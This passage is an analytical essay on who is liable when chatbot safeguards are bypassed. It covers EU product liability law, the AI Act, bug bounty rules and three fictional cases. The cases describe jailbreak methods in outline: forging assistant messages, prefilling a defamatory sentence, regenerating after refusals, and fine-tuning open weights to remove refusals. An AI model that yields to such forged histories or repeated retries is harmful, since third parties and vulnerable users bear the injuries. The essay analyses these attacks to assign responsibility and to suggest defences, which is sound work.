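Under Article 7, courts must consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use" when they decide whether it was defective. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. This probably covers a teenager who presses a regenerate button. An adult who forges a conversation to get dangerous instructions is much harder to include, but the directive doesn't mention conversation histories, so judges will have to decide how it applies to them.

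Terms of use do little to protect a company here, because the directive doesn't let it exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But if a defect in the product and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company still owes the victim the full amount. So a neighbour injured by a forger would be in a better position than a forger who injures himself, if the neighbour can prove that the product was defective.

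Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available to others takes on the manufacturer's liability. Editing a conversation history changes the model's input but not the product, so it is better described as use than as modification. Someone who alters an open-weight model's parameters to stop it refusing requests, and then sells the result, could count as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives the altered model away may escape this liability.

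The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data, but not damage to reputation. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and companies will probably argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is only information. An injured person could respond that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer.

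The EU AI Act sets duties in advance and has no compensation scheme. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, defined as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an ordinary general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside it. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and reduce systemic risks. Forging assistant messages is now a publicly known method, so a developer would have trouble explaining why its adversarial tests left it out.

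### When a jailbreak affects only the user's own session

Companies' security teams usually consider only whether somebody has gained access to another person's data or account. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws that allow this. When Google extended its programme to generative AI in October 2023, it excluded jailbreaks that produce prohibited content in the user's own session and directed people to report them through the product. OpenAI's bounty rules from April 2023 likewise excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of replies, unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of its services.

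By these criteria, forging a message in your own conversation usually isn't a vulnerability, but using the same technique to read another customer's conversation would be. The distinction makes sense for a team that protects accounts, and it spares the team from handling large numbers of reports about rude replies. But a user who forges messages only in their own session can still obtain instructions for a poison and hurt people who have never opened the app.

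Anthropic has run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks of the filters it built against weapons-related requests. It paid for attacks on the model in the attacker's own session because the people who might be harmed were outside that session. A company may therefore exclude jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty only because another team handles them, and the exclusion doesn't mean that it regards them as harmless or solely the user's fault. A plaintiff could cite the exclusion as evidence that the company knew users would try jailbreaks.

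Companies also back their terms of use with technical measures when they consider the threat serious enough. Anthropic, for example, forbids distillation in its terms of service and uses the prefix check to make distillation harder.

### Three invented cases

The following cases are fictional. They differ in the facts that matter most when dividing responsibility.

| | Adult who forges an offer | Teenager who regenerates | Blogger who publishes a forgery |
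|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Instructions for hurting someone | An answer while in distress | A scandal about a mayor |
| What the user does | Writes a false assistant message and accepts its offer | Presses a button five times | Forges a conversation and hides most of it |
| Who suffers | A neighbour | The teenager | The mayor, readers and the model's developer |
| What the provider could do | Check the history or filter the answer | Limit retries after a refusal and offer help | Help people verify the conversation |
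| Who bears most responsibility | The adult | The companies | The blogger |

If an adult with a developer account forges an assistant message offering instructions for a poison, accepts the offer, and uses the answer to injure his neighbour, he is guilty of the attack whatever the chatbot's developer did. The neighbour may also have a claim against the developer if it left out a reasonable safeguard, such as a filter that would have recognised the answer. No separate app company shares the blame, because the adult wrote the program that sent the history.

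A user who forged the conversation history and then poisoned himself by accident would have a weak claim against the developer, because he deliberately disabled the protection he now says should have worked. It would count against the developer if the model would have answered the plain question anyway, since the forgery would then show what he intended but wouldn't have caused the failure. It would also count against the developer if his account had already produced fifty refusals on the same subject, since the developer would have had a warning about him that a single request doesn't provide.

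The amount of effort the user made is a less useful guide to his responsibility. Forging one message takes a minute, and someone who spends that minute planning an attack is as blameworthy as someone who spends a week. But the developer should expect many people to try an attack that takes only a minute.

Suppose a 16-year-old using an ordinary app asks about ways to hurt herself. The app refuses and suggests a helpline. She presses regenerate five times, and the sixth reply gives her the information. If each reply has a 10% chance of being harmful, about 47% of people who see six replies will get at least one harmful answer. The company put the regenerate button beside the refusal, so it can hardly call pressing it extraordinary misuse. She may have broken the terms of use, but given her age and state of mind, that is weak evidence that she is at fault.

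The app company controls the button and can tell that she has rejected five refusals in a row. It could remove the option to regenerate after a refusal on this subject, or move her to a conversation designed for someone in crisis. The developer is responsible for the 10%, particularly if it had told the app company that the model reliably refused such requests. A company that does both jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is responsible for both failures.

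The company might reply that five of the six replies urged her to get help. OpenAI made a similar argument in the Raine case, citing more than 100 referrals. The Raines, for their part, say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam. Neither total shows what the worst reply contained or what effect it had. The five refusals are still relevant to causation, because a court has to ask whether the sixth reply contributed to the teenager's injury or whether she would have been hurt anyway.

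If a 40-year-old novelist pressed the same button to get the same information and nobody was hurt, there would be no injury to compensate, but the safeguard would have failed in the same way and the company would have the same reason to fix it.

Suppose a blogger wants to embarrass a mayor. He forges several replies in which the assistant agrees to make wild accusations, supplies the words "The most corrupt mayor in the country is", and lets the model finish the sentence. He then posts the sentence as the model's honest opinion. He is responsible for the deception because he lied about where the accusation came from. The developer could make conversations easier to verify, but it can't stop him from cropping the forged replies out of a screenshot.

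If the blogger also published the forged messages and left out the mayor's name, the post would be a fair demonstration of how easily people can steer the model. If he had asked a plain question and the model had named the mayor in its first reply, the developer would be much more responsible. The blogger could still be liable for repeating an accusation he had reason to doubt.

Suppose instead that he forged nothing, but regenerated the reply 10,000 times and published the only one that accused the mayor. The model did write the accusation, and a signed transcript would confirm that, but readers would assume the reply was typical, so he should have given the number of attempts. The developer couldn't dismiss the result as a trick, because at that rate, if a million people each asked the question once, about a hundred would get an accusation.
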